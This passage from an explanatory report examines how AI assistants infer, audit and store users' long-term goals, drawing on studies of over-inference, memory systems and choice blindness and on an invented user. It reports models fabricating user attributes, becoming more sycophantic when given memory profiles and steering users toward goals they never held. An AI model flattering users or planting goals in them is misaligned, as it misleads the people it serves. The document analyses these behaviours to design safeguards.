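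Other differences probably matter too. The survey sample covered a broad range of American adults, whereas 36 of the 46 people in the dilemma study were between 20 and 30, so the model may have had fewer differences to detect. The dilemma study also had no retest, but five pairs of its questions posed the same trade-off in different ways, and people took the same side in only 33 per cent of pairs. If their answers were that unstable, even a perfect interview could not have predicted many of them. Interview length seems to matter less, because removing 80 per cent of each transcript at random lowered accuracy on the survey only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

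Four of the researchers who reported the favourable result have a stake in Simile, a company that simulates people with AI, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They state that the data collection and first analyses predate both companies.

A model does well when the interview contains the answer or something close to it. If Mara tells the assistant about midwifery, it should be able to recover that later for her goal profile. Neither study shows that a model could infer a specific ambition a person never mentioned.

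### Interviews where the right answers were known

Both studies measured how well a model predicted particular answers, so they cannot show how many of a person's goals an interview would miss. Measuring that requires a complete list of the person's goals, which nobody has for a real person. Researchers can create a complete list for an artificial case in software engineering, where engineers interview a client to find out what a program has to do before they build it. The researchers decide in advance what the client wants.

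Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, asked students to play the owner of a ski resort or of a hair and nail salon who needs new software. The researchers had listed 12 requirements for the resort and 8 for the salon. A GPT-4o chatbot interviewed the students, and the researchers checked its summaries against the lists. Over 33 interviews, the chatbot fully elicited about 61 per cent of the requirements with the better of two prompts, and partly elicited another 13 per cent.

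Interviews using a three-sentence prompt uncovered more requirements than those using a prompt with detailed guidelines from the research literature, even though reviewers thought the interviews with the detailed prompt contained fewer common interviewer mistakes. An interview can seem well run and still miss requirements, so a developer should not judge a goal interview by its transcript alone.

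About a quarter of the requirements went undiscovered even though the students had read a description of what they were supposed to want. A real user has no description to read, so she might leave out more. But she knows her own life and, unlike the students, has a reason to care about the result. So the 61 per cent is only a rough guide to how much of Mara's life a goal interview might cover.

The study also counted only the scenario's requirements that the chatbot found, so adding false ones did not lower the score. The chatbot sometimes suggested features itself, such as a loyalty programme for the salon. If a student agreed, the summary would include a requirement that was not in the scenario. A test of a goal profile has to count false entries as well as missing ones.

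### Simulated users and automatic judges

Simulated users let researchers run this kind of test on a large scale. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) gives each simulated user a background, a personality and lasting preferences, then generates a series of events in that user's life. A language model plays the user in conversations with the assistant. The benchmark, LifeSim-Eval, has 120 users with ten events each.

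The assistant has to recognise both what the user asks for (explicit intentions) and what she needs but doesn't say (implicit intentions). Three language models grade the results from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored 79.5 on explicit intentions but only 52.2 on implicit ones, and the gap was more than 20 points for most models. When the assistants also had to use information from earlier conversations, their scores on implicit intentions fell as the history grew longer.

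LifeSim-Eval also tests whether an assistant can reconstruct the user's profile, which is closer to learning goals. Scores ranged only from about 57 to 65, with GPT-5 at 60.3 and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 58.5. The main results don't include a score for simply guessing the most common preferences, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 60 means the assistant learned much about the user. Letting the models keep a running summary of the user's preferences helped some improve over successive conversations, while others stayed flat or got slightly worse.

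The scores also depend on the language models that award them. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can recognise when a response properly uses what a user has said before. They generated 403 scenarios, each with one response that used the user's history correctly and one that misused it. In one example, a user first wants only online options and later becomes open to a mix of online and in-person ones. A response that still insists on online options uses real information that no longer applies.

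In a subset of 100 scenarios, people identified 94.4 per cent of the responses that failed to use relevant information. The best model with published results identified 63.9 per cent, and it wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the correct responses. Models often flagged a faulty response for the wrong reason, classifying it as using too much of the user's history when it had used too little. People identified only 56 per cent of the responses that overused the history.

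Under the benchmark's scoring rules, a baseline judge that labelled every response as overusing the history would have recognised 67.7 per cent of the errors, slightly more than any model with published results, but it would also have rejected every correct response. Newer models may well be better judges, but a developer who uses one to score goal profiles should have people check a sample of its decisions.

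Simulated users are useful for comparing two versions of an assistant and for finding mistakes before real people encounter them, but they cannot show that the assistant will learn what real people want. Researchers assign a simulated user's goals, so they cannot test whether she would endorse them on reflection. Her messages may also reflect those goals far more clearly than a real person's would, like the invented histories in Mem-PAL. A simulation cannot show how many people would agree to a goal because the assistant suggested it, or how many would regret it five years later.

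### An audit of Mara's profile

A test with real users can combine several of these ideas. In this invented example, Mara lists 18 goals before seeing her profile, so that its entries can't influence her list. The assistant's profile contains 20 entries. She accepts 13 of them as her goals, all of which are on her list.

Precision is the share of the profile's entries that are right, and recall is the share of her goals that the profile has found:

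precision = 13 / 20 = 65%

recall = 13 / 18 = 72%

The profile therefore misses five of her goals and has seven entries that she rejects. Both numbers are necessary, because a profile with the single entry "be a midwife" would have perfect precision but a recall of 6 per cent, and one that listed every ambition a nurse might have would have perfect recall but low precision.

These figures take Mara's answers at face value. To find out how readily she says yes, the developer mixes ten decoys in with the real entries. Decoys are plausible goals that did not come from her history and are not on her list. She accepts two of them, or 20 per cent. If she also accepts false entries in the profile 20 per cent of the time, and always accepts true ones, then

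share accepted = p + (1 − p) × 0.20

where p is the true precision. Since she accepted 65 per cent,

p = (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5625

Corrected precision is about 56 per cent, which means about 11 of the 20 entries are right and 9 are wrong, including 2 that Mara let through. The same correction would lower recall to about 63 per cent.

Whether the result needs correcting for politeness depends on who matched the 13 accepted entries to the list Mara wrote beforehand. If Mara did it with the profile in front of her, she might have decided that "progress in maternal healthcare" was close enough to "be a midwife", and the correction would be reasonable. If two other people did it without knowing which entries she had accepted, the original 65 per cent is probably more accurate than the corrected figure. A careful developer would report both.

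Ten decoys are also too few for a precise correction. A user who accepts two of the ten might have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent, which would put the corrected precision between roughly 64 and 21 per cent. The developer would have to combine results from many users before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

The decoys also need to be plausible. Almost everyone would reject "win the Tour de France", so including it wouldn't help measure politeness. Goals from the profiles of similar users are more plausible, but Mara may have one of them and have forgotten to list it, in which case the correction would be too large. After the test, the developer should tell her which goals were decoys and delete them from her profile.

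A baseline would show how much the assistant had learned about Mara in particular. The developer could give her a second list with the 20 most common goals among nurses of her age. If nine of those matched her own list, the developer could achieve 45 per cent precision knowing only her job and age, and the assistant's 65 per cent would look less impressive. The developer could also retest Mara by asking her to write her list again two weeks later. If only 15 of the original 18 goals reappeared, the developer could not reasonably expect the profile to match either list perfectly.

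Precision and recall also give every goal equal weight. The five goals the profile missed could all be minor plans for the garden, or they could include midwifery. Before showing Mara the profile, the developer could ask her to mark the few goals that matter most to her, then count those separately.

### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

If the assistant attaches a confidence score to each entry, the same audit can test its calibration, which is how closely those scores match the share of entries that turn out to be right. For example, if it gave ten of Mara's entries a confidence of 90 per cent and the other ten 60 per cent, good calibration would mean that about nine of the first ten and six of the second ten were right.

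| Stated confidence | Entries | Accepted | Share accepted | Share right after the decoy correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 38% |

The assistant is overconfident in both groups, and the correction makes the gap wider. Its scores do contain some information, since Mara accepted more of the entries it was surer about. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much. Using her uncorrected answers, it comes to 0.215. An assistant that gave every entry a confidence of 65 per cent would have scored about 0.228, so the improvement is

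1 − 0.215 / 0.228 = about 6%

Park and colleagues calculated a Brier skill score for 200 of their participants, comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often people in the whole sample gave each answer. A low score means that the assistant's stated probabilities barely separate its good guesses from its bad ones.

Calibration matters most when the assistant saves goals without asking. If it saved every goal with a confidence of 90 per cent or more, its confidence scores would imply one false entry in ten. On the corrected figures, one in four of the goals it saved for Mara would be false.

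## How assistants attribute goals that users never held

On the corrected figures, about nine of the 20 entries in Mara's profile were wrong. The right safeguard depends on what caused these errors, which an audit doesn't show. The model may have filled a gap with a stereotype or with its own assumptions about how people should live. It may have mistaken something Mara did for her brother for a goal of her own, or one evening's curiosity for an ambition. It may also have led her to agree with a goal it suggested, or acted on a wrong guess and treated her cooperation as proof that the guess was right.

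### How often models go beyond the evidence

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference with a benchmark called MirageBench. It contains 150 personas, or invented users, each with 15 attributes such as an occupation, hobbies and a living situation. The model receives only three facts about a persona, worded as casual remarks. For example, one persona is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The model must then write the user a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend away, choose a $100 birthday present, and describe the user's home and main source of stress.

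A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split each response into single claims about the user and sorted them into four categories. A grounded claim repeats what the user said, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotyped claim relies on what people in the user's job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated claim has no basis at all. The over-inference rate is then

(stereotyped + fabricated) / all claims

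A human annotator checked 400 claims for over-inference without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 95 per cent of them.

Twelve models produced 143,616 claims, with an average over-inference rate of about 42 per cent. Three-quarters of the over-inference was fabrication rather than stereotyping. The rate varied more by task than by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had the highest, at 49 per cent.

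| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| What stresses the user | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Birthday present | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

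(The paper's summary gives 59 per cent for the home.) Models invented details most often for the attributes that were hardest to infer from the three facts. A few casual remarks rarely settle what a user's goals are for the next five years, so those goals are probably more like her home than her birthday present. But none of the 15 attributes is a goal, so MirageBench does not test long-term goals directly. Its closest example is a fabricated claim that a user who had mentioned climbing and a cat was "looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure".

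The judge labelled each claim from the three facts alone, so a correct guess still counted as over-inference, and the 42 per cent is not a rate of false statements. Claims that the task took for granted also counted, such as an itinerary's statement that the user is planning a weekend trip. The tasks invited invention, since a letter of recommendation has to praise achievements and a remark about a cat contains none. The evidence was also very sparse, and the users were not real. An assistant with months of Mara's messages would have more evidence, but also more chances to misread it.

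Sun and colleagues tested the effect of stereotypes with 50 personas that fitted common assumptions about their jobs, 50 that defied them and 50 that did neither. Over-inference was 45 per cent for the personas that fitted, 44 per cent for the neutral ones and 37 per cent for those that defied the assumptions. All 12 models over-inferred more for the first of these groups than for the last. Users seem to get some protection from telling the assistant something surprising about themselves, but Mara, a nurse who asks about exercise and rotas, has not told it anything of that kind.

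Developers can test for this kind of error before an entry reaches the profile. They can remove everything from Mara's history except her job and age, then ask the model for her goals again. If it still lists "wants to move into management", it got that goal from its assumptions about nurses, which at best reflect a base rate. The assistant should then drop the entry or keep it only as a guess.

### Letting the model check itself

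Another possible safeguard is to have the model review its own claims. After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list the claims it had just made and sort them into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13 per cent of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge classified 49 per cent that way. Kimi K2.5 classified 58 per cent of its own claims as over-inferences, more than the judge's 43 per cent.

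Across the 12 models, the judge tended to find more over-inference in those that reported less of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, but its confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and several of the models come from the same companies. The researchers call the finding exploratory. They suspect that some models label more strictly than others, which would make the totals useless for comparing models even if the true correlation were zero.

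Self-review worked better for comparing responses from a single model. In pairs of responses from the same model, one with more over-inference than the model's median and one with less, the model's own review scored the worse response higher for over-inference 58 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer could therefore use a model's review to decide which of its entries to check first, but not which model to trust.

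Models also did far better when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of those items incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a gentler test than "unsupported", so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, it makes sense to separate writing for users from inferring their goals. If Mara asks for a flattering biography, the assistant can write one, but the step that updates her profile should treat only her own messages as evidence about her. Otherwise, the assistant could treat a line it made up for the biography as one of her ambitions a month later.

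### Tasks for other people and passing interests

All the facts in MirageBench are about the persona, so it cannot measure how often a model confuses a user with someone the user is helping. Research on memory systems suggests how this confusion could arise. These systems usually extract short notes from conversations rather than keeping them whole, and a note can record what the user talked about but omit the words that explained it.

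Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a closely related fault in three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In the study's artificial conversations, a user expressed a mistaken belief and an assistant replied. The notes the systems saved tended to keep the belief and drop the context that corrected it. Mem0, for example, reduced each conversation about a moral question to an average of 1.3 notes and 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

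An assistant could similarly reduce a conversation about Mara's brother's law-school application to "interested in law-school admissions". That note would be accurate but would leave out that the applicant was someone else. Each entry's provenance should therefore also record whom the task was for, or "unclear" if that isn't known. The extraction step should also read the assistant's replies for context, because Bensal and colleagues found that this reduced the errors in their test.

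Passing interests cause a different problem, because the user really was interested. Suppose Mara watches a documentary and spends an evening asking an assistant about beekeeping. A note in its memory that she "asked about beekeeping in May" is accurate. If the note is reworded to "interested in beekeeping", it is doubtful by July, and "wants to keep bees" was never true. Each rewording is small, and a system that regularly rewrites its summaries has many chances to make one.

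In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues tracked such guesses over time by having models keep a written memory of two personas through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 went from about 19 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15 by replacing most of its memory each time. Models were told to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so growth was expected, and two personas are too few for reliable numbers.

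The failure to remove contradicted entries is harder to excuse, since the instructions allowed models to remove them. The researchers saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of what the user said later. In the second round, GPT-5.5 inferred that one persona had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept that entry after the persona described visiting a big city for the first time.

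Assistants should therefore delete an inferred goal automatically after, say, three months without fresh evidence. The beekeeping goal would then disappear in August even if nobody noticed the mistake. The three months are arbitrary, and a user might go longer than that without mentioning a real goal, but losing a guess does little harm because the assistant can always ask. To stop the drift in wording, the assistant should also call a goal stated only if Mara has stated it herself. More evidence may raise its confidence in a guess, but the goal should still be recorded as a guess.

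### The model's idea of a sensible life

A model may also attribute to a user the goals it predicts for people in general. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the goals that people and GPT-4o come up with when they can choose freely. They asked 176 people to imagine a room containing 25 to 32 everyday objects and invent tasks to pass the time there. They gave GPT-4o the same task, and in one version they also gave it a real participant's values and thinking style.

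With that information, 74 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or making music. Only 5 per cent involved relaxation or the household, compared with 32 per cent of people's tasks. When another person was in the room, 58 per cent of people's tasks involved playing or talking together, but the model proposed far fewer of these. People who valued openness to change invented more novel tasks, but the model did not show this pattern when given their values.

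The study suggests that an assistant can know a user's values and still attribute the wrong goals to her. But it used GPT-4o, an old model, and looked at ways to spend an hour in a living room rather than life goals, so it doesn't show which ambitions a current model would favour.

Lu and colleagues also had 75 people rate the tasks without knowing who had invented them, and the raters found the model's tasks more fun and more novel. This is useful for people who want ideas, but it makes it harder to identify goals that the user already has. If the assistant offers Mara "build a balanced, creative life outside work", she might well find it more attractive than her own untidy list, so her approval wouldn't show that she already had that goal.

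The assistant should therefore keep other explanations open, including an unambitious one ("she needs the money") and the possibility that the user has no long-term goal. Comparing profiles across users can also help reveal goals that the model has added. If half of all profiles contain some version of work–life balance but few users ever bring it up themselves, the phrase probably comes from the model.

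### Why a user's "yes" is weak evidence

Asking Mara whether an entry is right would catch many of these errors. But people don't always have an answer ready, and how the assistant asks may help produce one.

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the way people are asked can determine which of two gambles they seem to prefer. One gamble offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor experiments had caused this reversal, but it survived their controls. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) states the general view that grew out of such findings, that people assemble preferences while answering instead of retrieving them from a stable store. This view fits someone who has never thought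 about the question, but it is probably too strong for Mara, who had a list of midwifery courses on her fridge before anyone asked.

People may also accept a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People objected at the time in only 13 per cent of trials. In the rest, they often explained why they liked the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. Wu repeated the procedure with 50 people choosing between pairs of AI responses, and they did not report 91 per cent of the swaps.

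Other laboratories have also found the effect, but its size varies widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of the changes to ratings they had given. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58.4 per cent of the political answers researchers had reversed. Personal relevance doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately noticed 11.1 per cent of swaps when the choice mattered to them and 9.5 per cent when it didn't.

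The political experiments are the most relevant to goals because they followed up with participants. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested 140 people, who marked their agreement with 12 policies on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the false answers. A week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those asked to explain "their" position. The team replicated the result with 232 people.

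There is less independent evidence that the change lasts. According to Strandberg and colleagues, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) tested choices between faces and found a shift soon afterwards but none after a week. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* tested choices about investments and pensions. When people missed a switch, 62 per cent of their responses still followed their original preference, and only 20 per cent implied a significant change.

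*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether choice blindness is as general as earlier work claimed. Researchers at Tübingen and Zurich measured the pupils of 64 people during two experiments, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. The researchers conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to mention it. If they are right, people know their own minds better than the original experiments suggested.

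Even then, confirmation would not be evidence that an entry is right. Mara might say "yes" without noticing that an entry is wrong, or notice the error and let it pass without agreeing. Trust may make her more likely to stay silent. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) made the experimenter seem less reliable, and people reported more of the mismatches. Users might therefore report fewer of the mistakes made by an assistant that is usually right, though nobody has tested this with goals.

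People also readily accept vague praise. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which each believed was written about them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, particularly for favourable descriptions. Most nurses would likewise accept "You want work that makes a real difference" as an accurate description of themselves.

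None of these experiments swapped a goal that someone had held for years. Mara would surely object if an assistant said her goal was to "become a lawyer". She is more likely to accept a goal close to her own, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that people were much better at noticing swaps when the pictures were clearly different. People who are still undecided are probably most at risk of accepting a goal they never held.

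Neutral wording helps with both. "Is this yours, someone else's, or neither?" gives Mara two ways to reject a wrong entry, while "You want to study law, right?" gives her one. The Strandberg results are also a reason to limit when a goal interview asks "why". Asking Mara why midwifery matters to her is safe once she has brought it up. But if the assistant only suspects that she wants to study law, asking her why invites her to justify a goal she doesn't have.

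### When memory makes the assistant more agreeable

The assistant may also agree with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, and a stored profile can increase this. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students each send a chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. They then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended by asking whether the writer had been wrong, and a response counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the writer was at fault.

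Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic responses 30 per cent of the time. Adding a memory profile of the student raised that rate by 45 percentage points. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 33 points and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 16. Full conversation histories had much smaller effects on these three models, between 2 and 12 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the histories raised the rate by 25 points, while the profiles made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's rate.

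The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction affected the models more than the information about the student did. Some models also became more agreeable after long stretches of unrelated text. The experiment therefore shows that the usual way of supplying a profile can make some models flatter a user more, but not that knowing the user better has this effect.

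Bensal and colleagues got a similar result with questions that had a right answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the answer suggested by the user's mistaken belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation. When it saw only a memory system's notes, the rate was 41.2 per cent with Mem0, 34.3 per cent with MemOS and 18.1 per cent with Zep. On science questions, the notes raised the rate only from about 1 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent, so the effect seems to depend on how much judgement the question requires.

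Long-term goals leave assistants a good deal of room for error. If Mara's profile says that she wants to study law and she asks whether leaving nursing would be a mistake, a sycophantic assistant will reassure her and miss the chance to discover that the entry is wrong. A developer can reduce this risk by having a second model check the entry against the original messages. That model should not see the rest of the profile or any instruction to personalise.

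False entries could presumably also affect what an assistant does, as true ones can. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that operate other software. When memory held true remarks about a user's character, such as impatience, the assistants chose worse settings in unrelated and sometimes safety-critical tasks. The average failure rate was 5.1 per cent without memory and over 50 per cent with it.

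### How the law-school entry confirms itself

These faults can combine, as in Mara's law-school entry. After her questions about admissions and student loans, the invented figures put the probability that she wanted to study law herself at 32 per cent. Suppose the assistant saves "wants to go to law school" anyway. The next time she logs in, it writes, "As you're planning to study law, here are three evening courses near your hospital. Shall I compare the fees?" Mara says yes because she thinks her brother might like one of them.

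An assistant that forgets it made an offer will treat Mara's "yes" as an unprompted request for law-school fees. If people who want to study law make that request ten times as often as other people who have asked about admissions and loans, the assistant's estimate that she wants to study law jumps to 83 per cent. But Mara was accepting an offer. If 90 per cent of people who want to study law would accept it, and 60 per cent of the others would too, her "yes" is only one and a half times as likely if she wants to study law, and the correct estimate is 42 per cent.

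| | Counting her replies as unprompted requests | Allowing for the assistant's offers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first offer | 32% | 32% |
| After she accepts one offer | 83% | 42% |
| After she accepts a second | 98% | 52% |

Even 52 per cent is too high, because she may have accepted both times just to help her brother, in which case the second acceptance adds almost no evidence.

The entry also changes what the assistant learns next. The assistant now talks so much about law courses that Mara has fewer occasions to mention midwifery. When the memory system condenses the month, it may write "planning to study law, comparing evening courses". This summary leaves out the offers, so the guess reads like a goal that she stated. If she later ignores a reminder about the admissions test, the assistant can attribute that to a busy week.

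No experiment has followed such a loop in a real person's goals, so nobody knows how common it is. There is some evidence for its separate parts, such as notes losing their context, models not withdrawing their guesses, and people letting mistakes pass.

The assistant can break the loop at several points. It could have stored "helping someone else apply" alongside its guess about law school and offered the courses "for whoever is applying". It should mark every reply to its own suggestions as prompted and give it little or no weight. The guess should expire on schedule if only prompted replies support it.

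A plain correction from Mara would probably work too. When users in the artificial conversations admitted their mistake, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent with Mem0. The assistant's own objections had made almost no difference to Mem0's notes. Saying "It's for my brother" should therefore have a strong effect, but Mara has to know there is something to correct. It would help if she could read her profile, or if the assistant asked who is applying.

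### Helping someone form a goal

All this caution could make an assistant rather useless. Many people have no particular goal and would like one, and good coaches, teachers and friends help them find one. If people partly construct their preferences in conversation, they will still be influenced by relatives and advertisers when an assistant refuses to suggest anything.

Jonas, an invented colleague of Mara's, is bored and asks the assistant what else he could do with his training. The assistant describes midwifery, teaching, research and occupational health, with the time and money each would take. He likes the sound of midwifery. Two months later, he mentions that he has been to an open day and is going to apply. The idea came from the assistant, but it seems to have done no harm.

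An assistant should count as leading a user to a goal when it presents its own idea as the user's. If the term covered every goal that somebody else suggested first, hardly anyone would have an endorsed goal. In the political experiments, the researchers shifted people's attitudes by misreporting what those people had said, without anyone arguing for the opposite view. An assistant does the same to Jonas if it writes "since you want to be a midwife" when he has only asked what midwives earn.

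By this test, the assistant may suggest goals when Jonas asks for ideas, as long as it offers real alternatives, including staying where he is, and says the ideas are its own. The profile should then record the goal as "suggested by the assistant in May, taken up by the user in July". A few weeks later, the assistant can ask him an open question about his plans without mentioning midwifery. If he brings up midwifery himself, that is better evidence than a second "yes", though he may just be remembering the earlier conversation.

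The test has a gap, because an assistant can be honest in every message and still push a user toward a goal. Suppose it suggests midwifery whenever Jonas complains about a shift, and always mentions the drawbacks. After a year he may want it mainly because he has heard about it so often, which is the kind of slow influence that Mitchell and her co-authors worry about. No single message would look wrong to a reviewer, so the assistant would have to count how often each of them raised the subject. If it raised midwifery nine times and Jonas raised it once, the profile should list midwifery as an idea he has heard a lot about, and the assistant should stop bringing it up.

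## Storing goals, keeping them current and using them

Mara's assistant may need her midwifery goal two years after the interview, when she asks a question that doesn't mention midwifery. It will also need details such as her own wording and the date. Whether those details survive depends on how the assistant's memory works.

### How persistent memory works

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so software around the model stores text about the user and adds some of it to the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, call this text external memory, as opposed to internal memory, which is held in the model's weights or working state. They list goals, preferences and constraints among the facts about a user that a system can store. External memory suits goals because a developer can trace, correct or delete a sentence far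 more easily than a change in a model's weights.

An assistant may save information when the user says "remember this", when the model detects a cue during the conversation, or when a background process reads old conversations and selects what to keep. The system then merges the new information with what it already holds. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, models maintain a written profile by adding, editing, removing and merging entries. When the user sends a new message, the system searches for entries that seem relevant, usually by shared words or similar meaning, and inserts them into the prompt.

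Merging can drop a goal or change its wording. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, each update dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of the profile's lines. When the profile could hold 4,096 tokens, 83 per cent of the ideas survived to the end, often in different words. With half that space, 63 per cent survived, and with twice the space, 91 per cent did.

A system could avoid these losses by giving the model the whole history every time, but GPT-5.5 then processed about 417,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,300 when it used a written profile. Using the profile lowered its overall score only from 53.4 to 49.4 per cent. But when a user vaguely described an old post or message and wanted it back, the score fell from 48.8 to 6.2 per cent, so a profile is a poor substitute for a link to the original message.

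Other designs lie between these two. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) compares systems that search the original conversations with several that reorganise them. Mem0 extracts separate facts, Zep connects facts in a graph that tracks time, and Letta lets the model manage its own storage. Zep recalled only 19 per cent of users' preferences in the paper's tests, the lowest of the 16 systems, even though a graph with dates seems ideal for goals that change.

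### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. It wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says these entries tended to go stale. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that they also weren't linked to specific conversations. If the list had said that Mara wanted to study law, she could not have traced the entry to a question she asked for her brother.

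In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past conversations and writes memories without being asked. At first this supplemented the list of saved memories. The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 replaces the list with a prose profile. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read and correct a summary of it. ChatGPT can also show some of the chats and files behind a personalised response, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may not show all of them.

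Background synthesis could help identify goals that people mention only in passing. If Mara wrote "once I'm a midwife" in a message about her pension, the process might record becoming a midwife as a goal. But it might also mistake her questions about admissions for an ambition, and because it runs outside the conversation, she couldn't object at the time.

OpenAI evaluates memory against three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. According to The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the new version still failed about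 a quarter of the time when the right answer depended on the date.

None of the three aims covers whether the user endorses what ChatGPT has recorded. This omission is odd, because OpenAI says in the same announcement that memory should help people accomplish meaningful goals. Suppose the profile falsely says that Mara is applying to law school this autumn. If the test took that entry as true, an assistant would meet all three aims by recalling it, suggesting suitable courses and changing it to "applied last autumn" in the new year. A fourth test could audit the recorded goals with decoys, as in Mara's case.

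### Claude and Gemini

Claude also saves information without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to memory during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. These memories are also available in Cowork, where Claude carries out longer tasks. A misunderstood goal could therefore quickly affect the work Claude does for the user, as well as its advice.

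Each Claude project has its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work*. This keeps a client's affairs out of unrelated conversations, but it works less well for goals. If Mara planned her midwifery application inside a project, Claude could not draw on that goal when she asked elsewhere whether she could afford a new car. Anthropic also says that users can switch memory off for a single chat. Mara could have done this whenever she helped her brother, but she would have had to remember to do it.

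Users of Google's Gemini can type what they want it to remember into a form, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. This is a simple way to record a goal in the user's own words. Gemini can also learn from past chats, a setting that was on by default when Google introduced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that draws on connected Google apps. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) reports that the feature selects only the most relevant information for each response.

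The more sources an assistant can read, the harder it is to delete a goal. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, a user must delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Google says, Gemini might find the information again in whichever source remains. OpenAI similarly tells users to delete a saved memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains it. Someone who has given up on a goal is unlikely to search a year of chats for every mention of it.

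### A record for each goal

Storing each goal in its own record, outside the profile that the model keeps rewriting, would solve some of these problems. The proposal below has not been tested. It uses Mara's half-marathon as its example, from her first questions about training, through a message in which she states the goal, to the interview in which she says she gave it up.

| Field | January | February | September |
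|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "May be training for a long race" | "Run the half-marathon on 11 October" | Unchanged |
| Stated or inferred | Inferred | Stated | Stated |
| Source | Three questions about training plans | Her message about entering the race | February message and her interview answer |
| Date of latest evidence | 17 January | 9 February | 20 September |
| Confidence that the goal is or was hers | 60% | 95% | 95% |
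| Scope | Questions about running | Exercise and weekend plans | Only if she brings up running |
| Status | Active | Active | Abandoned in the spring |
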